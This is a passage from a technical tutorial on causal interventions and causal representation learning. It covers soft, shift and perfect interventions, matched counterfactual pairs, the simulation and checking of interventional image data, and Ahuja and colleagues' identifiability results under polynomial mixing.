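A soft intervention changes the equation for Z2 but keeps some dependence on Z1. Replacing Z2 = 2·Z1 + N2 with Z2 = 0.5·Z1 + N2 lowers the covariance of Z1 and Z2 from 2 to 0.5. Turkoglu and colleagues also count changes to the noise as soft interventions. Doubling the noise, so that Z2 = 2·Z1 + 2·N2, raises the variance of Z2 from 5 to 8 and leaves its covariance with Z1 at 2.

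A shift intervention is a soft intervention that only adds a constant. If we add 3 to Z2, the means of Z2 and Z3 rise by 3, the mean of Z4 falls by 3, and every variance and covariance stays the same.

| Quantity | No intervention | do(Z2 = 3) | Z2 drawn from N(0, 1) | Z2 = 0.5·Z1 + N2 | Z2 = 2·Z1 + N2 + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z1 | N(0, 1) | N(0, 1) | N(0, 1) | N(0, 1) | N(0, 1) |
| Z2 | N(0, 5) | 3 | N(0, 1) | N(0, 1.25) | N(3, 5) |
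| Z3 | N(0, 6) | N(3, 1) | N(0, 2) | N(0, 2.25) | N(3, 6) |
| Z4 | N(0, 7) | N(−3, 2) | N(0, 3) | N(0, 3.25) | N(−3, 7) |
| Z5 | N(0, 2) | N(0, 2) | N(0, 2) | N(0, 2) | N(0, 2) |
| Covariance of Z1 and Z2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

The shift changes only the means because the system is linear. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) proves that this holds for linear systems and notes that it generally fails for nonlinear ones. For example, if Z3 were Z2² + N3, adding 3 to Z2 would raise the mean of Z3 from 5 to 14 and its variance from 51 to 231.

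Some interventions give the target new parents. Correa and Bareinboim describe a school where students choose whether to get tutoring, depending on their motivation. The school then makes tutoring compulsory for students with low grades and stops offering it to anyone else. Motivation no longer affects who gets tutoring, but past grades now do, so the graph has a new arrow from past grades to tutoring.

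The names of these interventions vary between papers. "Hard" sometimes means perfect, but Komanduri and colleagues treat perfect interventions as a generalisation of hard ones that allows random values. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) uses "perfect" in two ways. Its definition covers any intervention whose new distribution does not depend on the other variables, but it later reserves the term for interventions that put all the probability on one point. The safest check is whether the target's new equation still includes its old parents.

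### What cutting the arrows gains and loses

Random assignment is the standard intervention in medical trials, but *Interventions and Causal Inference* (Eberhardt and Scheines, 2006) argues that it is not always the best one. Its main advantage is that it removes the effect of common causes, including unrecorded ones. If nobody has recorded Z1, the passive correlation of 0.63 between Z2 and Z5 might suggest that one affects the other. When we draw Z2 at random, this correlation vanishes, while Z2 and Z3 still have a correlation of 0.71. Any variable still correlated with Z2 must be its descendant.

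After a mean shift, the correlation between Z2 and Z5 is still 0.63. Comparing the shifted data with the passive data is informative because the mean of Z3 has moved and the mean of Z5 has not. Eberhardt and Scheines show that such comparisons can sometimes identify an arrow despite an unrecorded common cause. They also give two different graphs over three recorded variables that soft interventions on all three fail to distinguish.

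The disadvantage of random assignment is that the data no longer show what causes the target. When we draw Z2 at random, the data look exactly as they would if Z1 had never affected Z2. With a shift, the effect of Z1 on Z2 remains visible. Eberhardt and Scheines conclude that neither kind of intervention is more informative in general.

Cost and ethics often determine which kind of intervention to use. Assigning people random incomes would be very expensive, and some of them would get too little to live on. A shift intervention, such as adding $10,000 a year to each person's existing income, avoids the ethical problem. Sometimes a perfect intervention may be impossible. Eberhardt and Scheines cite an argument by the philosopher John Campbell that an experimenter can make someone believe something, but cannot make the belief independent of what that person already thought.

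### Independent support

Under some soft interventions, the parents still affect how likely each value of the target is, but not which values are possible. Ahuja and colleagues illustrate this with images of two balls in a box. Normally, the first ball's position limits where the second can be. A perfect intervention on the second ball lets it appear anywhere in the box, and a soft intervention that only weakens the first ball's influence may do the same.

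The support of a variable is the set of values it can take. Two variables have independent support if every possible value of one can occur with every possible value of the other:

supp(Z1, Z2) = supp(Z1) × supp(Z2).

If the two variables each range over an interval, their scatter plot fills a rectangle. Ahuja and colleagues take the definition from *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021), which gives an example where the condition fails. A collection of animal photographs includes some of rabbits and some of the sea, but none of a rabbit in the sea, because rabbits don't swim.

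Independent support is weaker than independence. Leave the five-variable system aside for a moment, and let Z1 and U be independent and uniform on [0, 1]. Suppose that Z2 = (Z1 + U)/2. Then Z2 lies between 0 and ½ when Z1 = 0, and between ½ and 1 when Z1 = 1, so the support is not independent. Now let a soft intervention change the equation to

Z2 = U^(1 + Z1).

Whatever the value of Z1, Z2 takes every value from 0 (when U = 0) to 1 (when U = 1). The scatter plot fills the unit square, so the support is independent. The variables are still dependent, because the mean of Z2 given Z1 is 1/(2 + Z1), which falls from 1/2 to 1/3 as Z1 goes from 0 to 1.

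Ahuja and colleagues require the intervened variable's new equation to produce the same range for all values of its parents. Every perfect intervention meets this condition, but an intervention that only weakens a parent's influence may not. If Z2 = 0.1·Z1 + 0.9·U, then Z1 has little effect, but the range of Z2 still moves from [0, 0.9] to [0.1, 1] as Z1 goes from 0 to 1.

The independent support condition does not help in the five-variable system. With normal noise, Z2 can take any real value whatever Z1 is, so the two already have independent support before any intervention. Where Ahuja and colleagues rely on independent support, they also assume that each factor has a finite range.

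### How many targets, and how many values

Targeting several variables at once can reduce the number of experiments needed. Eberhardt and Scheines count the experiments needed to find every arrow among N recorded variables, assuming that there are no unrecorded common causes and that the data reveal every independence. With one target per experiment, the worst case takes N − 1 experiments, whether the interventions are perfect or soft. With several targets, log2(N) + 1 experiments are enough if the interventions are perfect, and one is enough if they are soft. For 16 variables, this is 15 experiments with single targets, 5 with several perfect interventions at a time, and 1 with several soft ones.

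Soft interventions need fewer experiments because they leave the arrows between the targets in place. If we randomise Z2 and Z3 together, we delete the arrow between them and learn nothing about it. But the single soft experiment needs more samples, since it relies on more independence tests, and those tests condition on more variables. The experiment counts also hold only if the interventions are independent of each other, so they do not hold in general for what Eberhardt and Scheines call "fat-hand" interventions, where one action changes two variables in a correlated way.

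Effects on several targets can also cancel. If we add 3 to Z2 and subtract 3 from Z3, the mean of Z2 rises to 3 while the means of Z3 and Z4 stay at zero, as if Z2 had no descendants. *Matching a Desired Causal State via Shift Interventions* (2021) uses this and proves that for any desired set of means, exactly one combination of shifts achieves it. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026) found that experiments with one to three random targets each were not necessarily better for learning a causal graph than single-target experiments, possibly because simultaneous changes are harder to separate.

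Experimenters also choose how many values to try for each target. The mean of Z3 is 0 under do(Z2 = 0) and 3 under do(Z2 = 3). Both the true equation, Z3 = Z2 + N3, and the alternative Z3 = Z2²/3 + N3 give these means. Adding do(Z2 = 6) distinguishes them, because the true equation gives a mean of 6 and the alternative gives 12. In their image experiments, Ahuja and colleagues used between one and nine values for each coordinate of the balls.

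Random assignment covers many values in one dataset. Correa and Bareinboim point out that the randomised samples in which the target has a particular value follow the same distribution as under a do-intervention with that value, because nothing else influenced which samples received it. Some values may be rare. A draw from N(0, 1) exceeds 3 about once in 740 draws, so an experimenter interested in Z2 = 3 should use a wider distribution or set the value directly. If the target is a hidden factor, a learner must find the factor before it can select samples by that factor's value.

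### Known and unknown targets

Experimenters do not always know which variables they have changed. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) gives the examples of gene editing, which may alter unintended genes, and chemicals that act on more mechanisms than planned. Some methods, including the one by Turkoglu and colleagues, therefore estimate the targets from the data along with the graph.

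When the factors are hidden, the learner has no names for them, so "known" targets can only mean that it knows which datasets share a target. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that if every intervention has a single target, this knowledge is equivalent to knowing the targets up to a relabelling of the factors. Suppose datasets A and B share one target and dataset C has another. The learner can call the first target "factor 1" and the second "factor 2". Without that information, it has to infer from the data whether the interventions in A and B act on the same mechanism or on two different ones.

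### Matched pairs and the three levels

In unpaired data, every sample has its own noise, so no interventional sample corresponds to a particular observational one. A matched pair shows the same case with and without the intervention. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) defines a procedure for generating such pairs when the factors are hidden. The procedure draws all the noise terms, solves the equations and produces the first image. It then randomly chooses a target or no target, and gives any chosen target a new random value that does not depend on its parents. It keeps every other noise term unchanged, solves the equations again and produces the second image.

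The same idea works with a fixed value. The simulation in the previous section produced such a pair by using the same noise draws with and without do(Z2 = 3). Z1 stayed at 1 and Z5 at 0, whereas in unpaired samples they would differ by chance. Z3 rose from 1.7 to 3.2, so the effect of the intervention on Z3 in this one case is 1.5. Matched pairs can be shuffled into two ordinary unpaired datasets, so they contain at least as much information as unpaired data.

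The extra information belongs to a different level of what Bareinboim and colleagues call Pearl's causal hierarchy. The first level, seeing, covers what we can learn from passive observation. The second, doing, covers how a system behaves under an intervention. The third, imagining, covers what would have happened to the same case under different circumstances, and is described by the joint distribution of one case's outcomes in two or more situations. Unpaired interventional data are on the second level, whether the intervention is perfect or soft and whether or not the targets are known. Matched pairs are on the third because they are samples from that kind of joint distribution.

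Changing one equation shows the difference. Suppose an alternative model has Z3 = Z2 + N3 when Z2 is below 2, and Z3 = Z2 − N3 otherwise. Normal noise is symmetric around zero, so in both models Z3 has distribution N(Z2, 1) for any value of Z2. The models therefore give the same distributions for passive data and for unpaired data from any of the interventions on Z2 above. But the matched pair is enough on its own to tell them apart. N3 is 0.2 in that pair, so the alternative model gives Z3 = 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 after the intervention, a rise of 1.1 instead of 1.5.

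Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for variables with finitely many values, second-level (interventional) information almost never settles every third-level (counterfactual) question. One exception is a variable that always copies its parent, which leaves no noise to hold fixed. In their medical example, they calculate from the full equations that only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug. No trial could measure this directly, because nobody can go back and treat those patients.

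Matched pairs are hard to get. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026), which plans experiments by cost, classifies the joint outcome of one person with and without physical activity as an assumption, whereas a trial can measure the outcome under either condition alone. Matched pairs are easy to get in simulators because a program can reuse the same random draws. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) describes comparing two actions in a simulated physical task under the same hidden disturbances, such as friction.

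Liu, Alahi and colleagues (2023) say in *Causal Triplet* that perfect pairs of this kind are largely absent from nature. A robot can come close to producing one by moving a single object and leaving the rest of the scene alone. Liu and colleagues call the pairs that an agent can produce this way "actionable counterfactuals". Even then, the camera angle may change between the two pictures. In our example, if N5 takes a new value between the two observations, Z5 changes even though the intervention on Z2 cannot affect it. A learner that assumes matched noise may then mistake Z5 for another target.

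The table compares the main options with a passive dataset or, where it says so, with a simpler intervention.

| Choice | What it costs | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Do-intervention with one value | Full control of the target | The effect on descendants at that value, without confounding by common causes |
| Several values, or random draws | More datasets, or enough draws to cover the range | How the effect varies with the target's value |
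| Soft intervention | Less control, but common causes still confound the target and its descendants | A changed mechanism in which the parents' influence remains visible |
| Soft intervention with independent support | Enough control to make the same values possible whatever the parents are | A joint range that no longer depends on the parents, as under a perfect intervention |
| Mean shift | Often the cheapest and least intrusive option | A change in the means of descendants, and in linear systems nothing else |
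| Several targets instead of one | Effects that may cancel or be hard to separate | Information about more mechanisms per experiment |
| Known instead of unknown targets | Checks for unintended effects | Which mechanism changed, or which datasets share a target |
| Matched pairs instead of unpaired data | Noise that stays the same, which usually requires a simulator or a tightly controlled scene | The effect on each individual case |

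## Producing interventional training data

With a simulator, an experimenter who has chosen the targets and the kind of intervention can produce the data with a short program:

```
for each environment e:
    repeat n times:
        draw the noise terms N_1, …, N_d
        for each variable Z_i, causes before effects:
            if Z_i is the target in e:
                Z_i ← the value chosen for e
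            else:
                Z_i ← f_i(parents of Z_i, N_i)
        x ← g(Z_1, …, Z_d)
        save x with the label e
```

The observational environment has no target, so every variable follows its own equation. For a perfect intervention with random values, the program draws a new value of the target for each sample. For a soft intervention, it uses the altered equation. The program computes causes before effects, so the target has its new value before the program computes the target's children. Running the inner loop twice on the same noise, with and without the intervention, gives a matched pair.

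The label e identifies which dataset an image belongs to, but not necessarily which factor changed or what value it took. The experimenter should also save the factor values in a file the learner never reads, since most checks of the data need them.

### From four numbers to a picture

Ahuja and colleagues drew their two-ball images in colour, at 64 by 64 pixels, using PyGame, a library for writing simple video games. In one version, the balls' four coordinates are independent. In two others, ball 1's coordinates affect ball 2's through either linear or nonlinear equations.

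Suppose the target is ball 2's vertical coordinate. The program computes ball 1's position and ball 2's horizontal coordinate as usual, sets ball 2's vertical coordinate to the chosen value, and passes all four numbers to the drawing routine. Every picture in this dataset shows ball 2 at the same height, while ball 1's position varies as it does in the passive data. Detecting the intervention requires looking at many pictures together, because any one of them could also have appeared in the passive data.

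If the target is one of ball 1's coordinates, the program has to compute ball 2's position from the new value, so both balls may move. Cutting ball 1 out of the finished picture and pasting it elsewhere would leave ball 2 where it was, resulting in a combination of positions that the equations might never produce.

Whether an experimenter can intervene on a shadow depends on how the program produces it. *FlexCausal* (2026) uses a dataset called Pendulum, in which the angle of a pendulum and the position of a light determine the length and position of a shadow. It also uses 12,000 images made with the 3D software Blender, in which the size and position of a filter determine the size of its shadow. After the light is moved in such a scene, the shadow must be computed again. If the program treats the shadow's length as a separate variable, an experimenter can also set it to a length that the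 light would never produce. If the rendering engine casts the shadow automatically, the shadow is part of the mixing function and cannot be the target of an intervention.

### Simulators, robots and gene screens

Simulators come closest to the ideal, since the experimenter controls the equations, the noise and the camera. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides about 200,000 images and 3 million video frames from 24 simulated scenes, including robot manipulation and traffic. Users can change the causal structure and the history of interventions to meet exactly the conditions a method's theorem requires. However, success under those conditions is little evidence that the method will work on data that weren't designed to meet them.

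Setting a robot's joint angle with a motor is about as direct as an intervention on a real object can be, but the other joints may move slightly. As Resani and Shi (2026) note in *Do-JEPA*, real trials also don't share the same noise or exact starting state, so the differences between them are noisy and may be biased.

Ahuja and colleagues also name genetic perturbations as a source of interventional data. In a typical screen, biologists disable or weaken a different gene in each group of cells and measure the activity of thousands of genes in every cell. This produces many environments with known labels. Weakening a gene is usually a soft intervention, because the cell still regulates the gene's remaining activity. The measurement destroys the cell, which rules out matched pairs. If the hidden factors are processes that involve many genes, an intervention on one gene may act on several factors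 or on none.

### Images from a generator

Another approach is to let a neural network make the pictures. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, divide an image into three parts with separate mechanisms: the object's shape, its texture and the background. The shape is a mask with the value 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) gives the rule that combines them at each pixel:

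image = shape · texture + (1 − shape) · background.

During training, the mechanisms for shape, texture and background all receive the same class label and noise, and together they learn to reproduce the output of an existing image generator. Afterwards, each mechanism gets its own label and noise, so an image can combine one animal's outline with another's fur and an unrelated landscape. In the model, this is a perfect intervention that sets all three parts to random values at once. Komanduri and colleagues describe the intended use as training a classifier on these images so that it relies on shape and ignores texture and background.

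Sauer and Geiger assume that the causal structure is known and build it into the network. An ordinary generator has no such structure, so asking it for a picture with some attribute amounts to conditioning rather than intervening. Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026) give an example of the resulting error in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation Under Unobserved Confounding*. They made images of the digits 0 and 1 on green or blue backgrounds, with an unrecorded variable affecting both the digit and the colour. Setting the digit to 1 should make the background blue 60% of the time, but a variational autoencoder trained on the passive images made it blue 81% of the time, and a diffusion model 77%. Setting the digit to 0 should make it blue 40% of the time, but the autoencoder did so 61% of the time, the same proportion as in the passive data.

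A fourth network, which uses a causal graph, came close for the digit 1 (62%) but not for 0 (58%). Better training would not necessarily help, because the observed frequencies of digits and colours are compatible with any figure from 42% to 88% for the digit 1. Chen and colleagues varied one training setting and obtained models with similar reconstruction errors but estimates ranging from 54% to 83%. Generated images are interventional data only to the extent that the generator's causal assumptions are correct.

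### A robot arm with six joints

In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network could learn the joint angles of a robot arm from greyscale images of 128 by 128 pixels alone. They used a simulated Franka Emika Panda arm and varied six of its seven joints.

With one camera, the interventions target only joints 2, 4 and 6, which move the arm mainly within the camera's plane. For each data point, the program first draws all six joint angles at random to produce an observational image. It then redraws the angle of one target joint from a distribution with a different mean and holds the other angles constant. It does this twice for each target, once with a higher mean and once with a lower one, which gives six interventional images. These are perfect interventions, but they are not do-interventions because the new angles are random. Each interventional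 image forms a matched pair with its observational image, although the learning method treats the images as unpaired.

The other joints also move the arm towards or away from the camera, so the full experiment used two cameras. Each data point has 2 observational images and 24 interventional ones (two interventions on each of six joints, captured by both cameras). The 10,000 data points therefore contain 260,000 images.

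In one version of the full experiment the angles are independent, and in another they follow equations with randomly chosen coefficients:

J3 = 0.88·J2 + ε3

J5 = 0.26·J3 + ε5

J6 = 0.24·J1 + 0.31·J2 + 0.37·J3 + 0.15·J5 + ε6

The program imposes these relations between the joints, not the arm's mechanics. After an intervention on joint 2, it must compute new values for joints 3, 5 and 6, in that order. Raising joint 2 by one unit raises joint 6 by 0.67, of which only 0.31 is a direct effect. The printed equation for an intervention on joint 1 omits ε6, probably by mistake, but a program that followed it would change joint 6's mechanism as well as joint 1's.

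The learning method compares the two interventional datasets for the same joint. By the truncated factorisation, their densities share every factor except that joint's, so their ratio depends only on the joint's angle. First, an autoencoder compresses the images. A classifier then learns to tell the two datasets apart, which gives an estimate of the log of this ratio. The gradient of the estimate shows which changes in the compressed image make one dataset more likely than the other. A second autoencoder then learns to rebuild the compressed image while keeping each joint's gradient confined to a single output, which should then follow that joint's angle.

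The table gives the correlation between each estimated angle and the true one.

| Setup | Joint 1 | Joint 2 | Joint 3 | Joint 4 | Joint 5 | Joint 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One camera, independent angles | – | 0.949 | – | 0.975 | – | 0.957 |
| Two cameras, independent angles | 0.874 | 0.979 | 0.634 | 0.950 | 0.679 | 0.884 |
| Two cameras, angles linked by equations | 0.921 | 0.966 | 0.788 | 0.976 | 0.742 | 0.756 |

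Joints 3 and 5 were the hardest when the angles were independent. The classifiers also performed worse on these joints, and Acartürk and colleagues suggest that interventions on them produce less distinct images.

The method was trained without recorded angles, but its evaluation used 1,000 labelled samples to set the scale and zero point of each output. When the joint angles were independent, the root-mean-square error was about 7 degrees for joint 2 and 27 degrees for joint 3. On four of the joints, the method was about as accurate as the supervised system RoboPEPP when that system was trained with labels for 5% of the poses. RoboPEPP was much more accurate when trained with labels for every pose, with errors of about 2 degrees for joint 2 and 5 degrees for joint 3.

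A second experiment used video instead of separate poses. In each of six environments, a controller moved one joint by at least 0.5 radians and gave the others target angles less than 0.05 radians away. Successive frames were strongly dependent and there was no observational dataset, so the method compared the first half of each video with the second. The goal was only to collect the information about all six angles in six designated outputs, not to separate the joints. In a network with 32 outputs, the designated six explained 61% of the variation in the angles, compared with 23% for a network trained only to reconstruct the images. These figures come from a single random seed. The same paper's theorem on when a group of targets can be recovered as a block does not cover this kind of data.

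### Running the same moment twice

Resani and Shi study world models, which are networks that predict what will happen after an action. They intervene on the action, which is a known input, so they do not have to find a hidden factor before changing it. Ordinary training data show only what happened after the action, and part of any change would have happened without it.

One method saves a simulator's state, including that of its random number generator, and runs it forward twice. One run uses the action being studied and the other uses a reference action, usually doing nothing. Everything else is kept the same, including all later actions. An encoder turns the resulting images into vectors, and the difference between the two vectors is the effect of the action in that situation. A network learns to predict this difference as well as the outcome of each run.

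Resani and Shi trained a control model on both runs without comparing them, to separate the benefit of the comparison from the benefit of having more images. In one test, they further trained an existing world model on 10,000 pairs from Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. They had arranged half of the pairs so that the block moved. The comparison reduced the error in predicted effects, measured in the model's representation, by 28%. The reduction was 11% on actions sampled without regard to their outcome, where the block moved only 6.5% of the time. But for the pairs in which it did move, the error in the block's predicted movement was 3% higher than the control's. With training and testing on natural sequences of actions instead, that error was 13.5% lower.

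In CausalWorld, where a simulated robot finger pushes a block, the comparison reduced the error in predicted effects by about 20% when the block's mass and friction changed. However, models trained this way from scratch were over 50% worse at predicting what would actually happen. Adding the comparison only at the end of training avoided nearly all of this loss of accuracy, but reduced the error in predicted effects by less. A model built on a fixed, pre-trained encoder, trained with the comparison and some additional training terms, did worse than the control at predicting both actual outcomes and effects.

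The pairs can also show where an action enters a system. In a synthetic test, four objects formed a ring in which each one affected the next. Three nuisance variables were strongly correlated with the action during training, although the action could not affect them. A model trained only to assign each action to a single variable chose a nuisance variable in every test case. A second model, also trained on which variable changed first in each pair, chose the correct object 99.95% of the time. The second model also used a different tuning setting, so the added training signal may not account for the whole improvement.

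### Mistakes and their traces in the data

An easy mistake is to overwrite the target after computing all the other variables, which leaves its children with their old values. In the running example, one set of noise draws gave Z = (1, 1.5, 1.7, −1.3, 0). The correct result of do(Z2 = 3) is (1, 3, 3.2, −2.8, 0), but a late overwrite gives (1, 3, 1.7, −1.3, 0). Over many samples, Z3 keeps its old distribution, N(0, 6), and its old covariance of 2 with Z1, which should be zero. The difference Z3 − Z2 has mean −3 and variance 6, when it should have mean 0 and variance 1.

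Filtering passive data for samples with Z2 near 3 leaves the equations unchanged but shifts the mean of Z1 from 0 to 1.2, as calculated earlier. With 1,000 samples, the standard error of that mean is about 0.03, so comparing it with the mean in the unfiltered data will reveal the shift.

Filtering can also happen by accident. The simulator that Acartürk and colleagues used for their videos rejects impossible poses, such as those in which the arm passes through the table. Suppose a simulator of the running example rejects any sample in which Z1 + Z2 exceeds 4. After do(Z2 = 3), it rejects every sample with Z1 above 1, and the mean of Z1 in the remaining samples is −0.29. The experimenter should record how many samples the simulator rejects in each environment.

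Moving several factors at once changes more than one mechanism. If a faulty program sets Z2 to 3 and also adds 1 to Z5, the mean of Z5 rises to 1. Filtering has a similar effect on Z5 but also shifts Z1. The faulty program leaves Z1 centred on zero and changes the relation between Z1 and Z5.

Using a different camera or renderer for one dataset does not change the factor values. All the equations still hold, but the images differ between datasets for reasons unrelated to the target. This is a particular risk for a method like the one in the arm study, which learns from a classifier that tells datasets apart. If one dataset were slightly darker, the classifier could succeed using brightness alone. Changes to the test images alone can also affect results. Covering a sixteenth of each test image with a white square reduced the correlation for joint 6 from 0.884 to 0.768.

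If the target is set to too few levels, its recorded values will cluster at a few points, while the passive data cover a whole range. Ahuja and colleagues got poor results on their ball images with one value per coordinate, and adding more values helped. One way to check whether there are enough levels is to leave one out of training and test the learned model on it.

Video frames can be too far apart in time to show which effects are direct. If A affects B and B affects C, but B and C have both responded by the next frame, the data look the same as if A affected each of them directly. In a test with six objects in a ring, Resani and Shi's score for recovering the direct arrows fell from 0.999 to 0.337 when four stages of the process occurred between consecutive frames. The model's prediction error hardly changed, so it could not be used to detect the failure.

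Resani and Shi also describe two mistakes in their early data. In one, the program restored the positions of objects but not the simulator's internal record of collisions, so replays that should have been identical differed by up to 1.6 units. In the other, they separately sampled pairs in which the block moved and pairs in which it did not, and the two groups had different starting positions. When a classifier was shown only the setups of one pair of each kind, it could tell 83% of the time which was the pair in which the block moved. They rebuilt the dataset by running both branches first, labelling each pair by its outcome and then matching the groups on their starting conditions. The classifier's success rate fell to 50%, which is chance.

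### Checking a dataset

An experimenter who has the factor values can test each part of the procedure directly. The table shows how, using do(Z2 = 3) as an example, and what can still be tested with only images.

| Test | Correct result | With images only |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the target | Z2 is 3 in every sample | Not possible |
| Compare non-descendants with the passive data | Z1 and Z5 have mean 0, variances 1 and 2, and covariance 1 | Not possible |
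| Check the other mechanisms | Z5 − Z1, Z3 − Z2 and Z4 + Z3 each have mean 0 and variance 1 | Not possible |
| Run the program twice with the same noise and no intervention | Identical results | Possible in a simulator |
| Run it with the same noise, with and without the intervention | Only Z2, Z3 and Z4 differ | Shows whether the image changes, but not which factors did |
| Render the same factor values in every environment | Identical images | Possible with a fixed reference scene |
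| List the levels of the target | Several values across its range | Possible only if the experimenter recorded the settings |
| Train a classifier to separate two batches from the same environment | Accuracy at chance | Possible |

The classifier test is useful outside simulators. An experimenter can collect a fresh observational batch alongside each interventional one. If a classifier can tell the observational batches apart, something other than the intervention has changed, perhaps the lighting or the camera. A classifier should also separate the interventional images from the observational ones, since otherwise the intervention has probably had no visible effect. But separating them doesn't show that the intended factor caused the difference.

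A small labelled sample makes more tests possible. Before training one of their models, Resani and Shi checked whether a linear function of the encoder's output could predict the objects' positions. It located the block to within about 5 pixels, compared with 113 for a trivial guess. With an encoder they had built earlier, the error was 75 pixels, and they discarded that encoder.

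## Recovering hidden factors from do-intervention data

A learner receives images and environment labels, but no factor values. In data from do(Z2 = 3), however, Z2 has the same value in every image, so Ahuja and colleagues trained the encoder with the constraint that one of its outputs be constant on that dataset. They proved that if the mixing function is a polynomial and the factors vary enough, an output that meets this constraint depends only on Z2. The method does not require knowing which factor the experimenter set or that its value was 3.

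### Polynomial mixing and room to vary

The mixing function g must be a polynomial of degree p. With two factors and p = 2, every recorded number is a weighted sum of the six terms 1, z1, z2, z1², z1·z2 and z2². The weights form a matrix G, with a row for each recorded number and a column for each term. Ahuja and colleagues require the columns of G to be linearly independent. We can then compute each term, including z1 and z2 themselves, as a weighted sum of the recorded numbers, so two different settings of the factors never produce the same data.

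This takes at least as many recorded numbers as there are terms, and the number of terms grows quickly with the number of factors and the degree. Six factors and degree 2 give 28 terms, while ten factors and degree 3 give 286. Fewer recorded numbers are enough if g lacks many of the terms.

The theorem also assumes that the support of the factors has a non-empty interior. For two factors, this means the possible pairs of values fill some patch of the plane, however small. Two factors that are always equal violate this assumption because their pairs lie on a line. The factors may otherwise depend on each other in any way, and the theorem makes no assumption about their causal graph.

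### Counting degrees

In the first step, the learner trains an encoder f and a decoder h to reconstruct both the passive and the interventional data perfectly. The decoder must be a polynomial of the same degree as g. The encoder can be any function whose outputs fill some region of d dimensions. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the estimated factors are then an affine function of the true ones,

ẑ = A·z + c,

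where A is an invertible matrix and c is a list of constants.

The case of one hidden factor z, three recorded numbers and degree 2 shows why. The three recorded numbers are the outputs of the decoder, so each is a polynomial of degree at most 2 in ẑ. By the assumption on G, both z and z² are weighted sums of these numbers, so they too are polynomials of degree at most 2 in ẑ. Write the first as

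z = α + β·ẑ + γ·ẑ².

If γ were not zero, squaring this equation would give z² a term γ²·ẑ⁴. But z² has degree at most 2 in ẑ, and two polynomials that agree over an interval must have the same coefficients. So γ is zero, and z is a linear function of ẑ plus a constant. The general proof applies the same argument to the highest-degree terms. If some z_i had degree k in the estimated factors, with k at least 2, then z_i to the power p would have degree kp, which is more than the decoder can produce.

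The restriction on the decoder is essential. Suppose the encoder returned the cube root of z. Then z = ẑ³ and z² = ẑ⁶, so a decoder of degree 6 or a flexible neural network could reconstruct the data perfectly, but a decoder of degree 2 could not. If the degree of g is unknown, Ahuja and colleagues suggest starting with a high degree and lowering it until reconstruction succeeds. For this to work, the decoder's coefficient matrix must also have linearly independent columns. The degree-6 decoder fails this condition because several of its columns are zero.

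An affine ambiguity is much smaller than an arbitrary invertible one, but it still leaves the factors mixed. For example, rotating two factors by 45 degrees is an affine map, and so is replacing them with their sum and difference.

### An output that stays constant

The second step uses the intervention. After the first step, each output of the encoder has the form

ẑ_k = a_1·z1 + … + a_d·zd + b.

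With two factors, z1 and z2, the learner's output might be 0.8·z1 + 1.5·z2 + 0.2. In data from do(Z2 = 3), this output equals 0.8·z1 + 4.7, which ranges from 3.9 to 5.5 as z1 goes from −1 to 1. To make the output constant on these data, the learner has to reduce the coefficient of z1 to zero. The coefficient of z2 can keep any value because z2 does not vary in these data.

With more factors, several terms could vary and still cancel. The sum 0.8·z1 − 0.8·z5 is constant if z1 and z5 always differ by the same amount. Ahuja and colleagues therefore also assume that, in the interventional data, the factors other than the target fill some region of d − 1 dimensions. Now take a point inside that region and move one of these factors, z_j, by a small amount θ while holding the others still. The new point is also possible under the intervention, so the output must have the same value there. But the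 output has changed by a_j·θ, so a_j is zero. Repeating the argument for each of the other factors leaves

ẑ_k = a_i·z_i + b,

where z_i is the target. The relation between ẑ and z is the same in all the data, so this equation also holds for passive images, in which the target varies.

The value the experimenter chooses can affect whether the other factors vary enough. Suppose we change the third equation of the running example to Z3 = Z2·N3. Setting Z2 to 0 then makes Z3 zero in every image. An output that follows Z3, or any mixture of Z2 and Z3, would be constant on these data and so pass the test. Setting Z2 to 3 avoids the problem.

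An output that is constant on all the data, passive and interventional, would also satisfy the constraint. All its coefficients would be zero, so A would have a row of zeros and could not be invertible. The requirement that the encoder's outputs fill a d-dimensional region excludes this case, because a constant output would confine them to fewer than d dimensions. The learner therefore has to impose the constraint together with the requirements of the first step.

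With one do-intervention on each factor, a learner can recover all the factors up to order, scale and zero point. If the experimenter intervenes on only some factors, the learner can recover those, but the others remain mixed. If two datasets come from interventions on the same factor, they produce outputs that are linear functions of each other, which the learner can detect.

### The two-stage algorithm

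In the first stage of the algorithm, the learner minimises the reconstruction loss over passive and interventional data. In the second stage it leaves the encoder as it is and takes each interventional dataset in turn. For dataset i it draws an arbitrary number t_i between 0 and 1, and looks for a list of weights γ_i that minimises the average of

(γ_i · f(x) − t_i)²

over that dataset only. The weighted sum γ_i · f(x) is the estimate of the factor that the experimenter set in dataset i.

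Suppose the first stage has returned the sum and difference of two factors, u1 = z1 + z2 and u2 = z1 − z2. The learner receives data from do(Z2 = 3) and randomly draws 0.6 as the value its output must take on every interventional image. The weights on u1 and u2 must be equal and opposite to cancel z1. Weights of 0.1 and −0.1 give 0.1·u1 − 0.1·u2 = 0.2·z2, which is 0.6 when z2 = 3. For a passive image with z2 = −2, the same weights give −0.4. The learner has recovered z2 at one-fifth of its true scale, and it can't determine the true scale because the recovered scale depends on the random draw.

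The second stage has no reconstruction loss to rule out a constant output. A regression with an intercept would fit the data perfectly with every weight at zero and the intercept at 0.6. Ahuja and colleagues turned off the intercept in their polynomial experiments. Without it, zero weights give an output of 0, which misses the target, so the regression has to use the encoder's outputs.

### Tests with polynomial mixing

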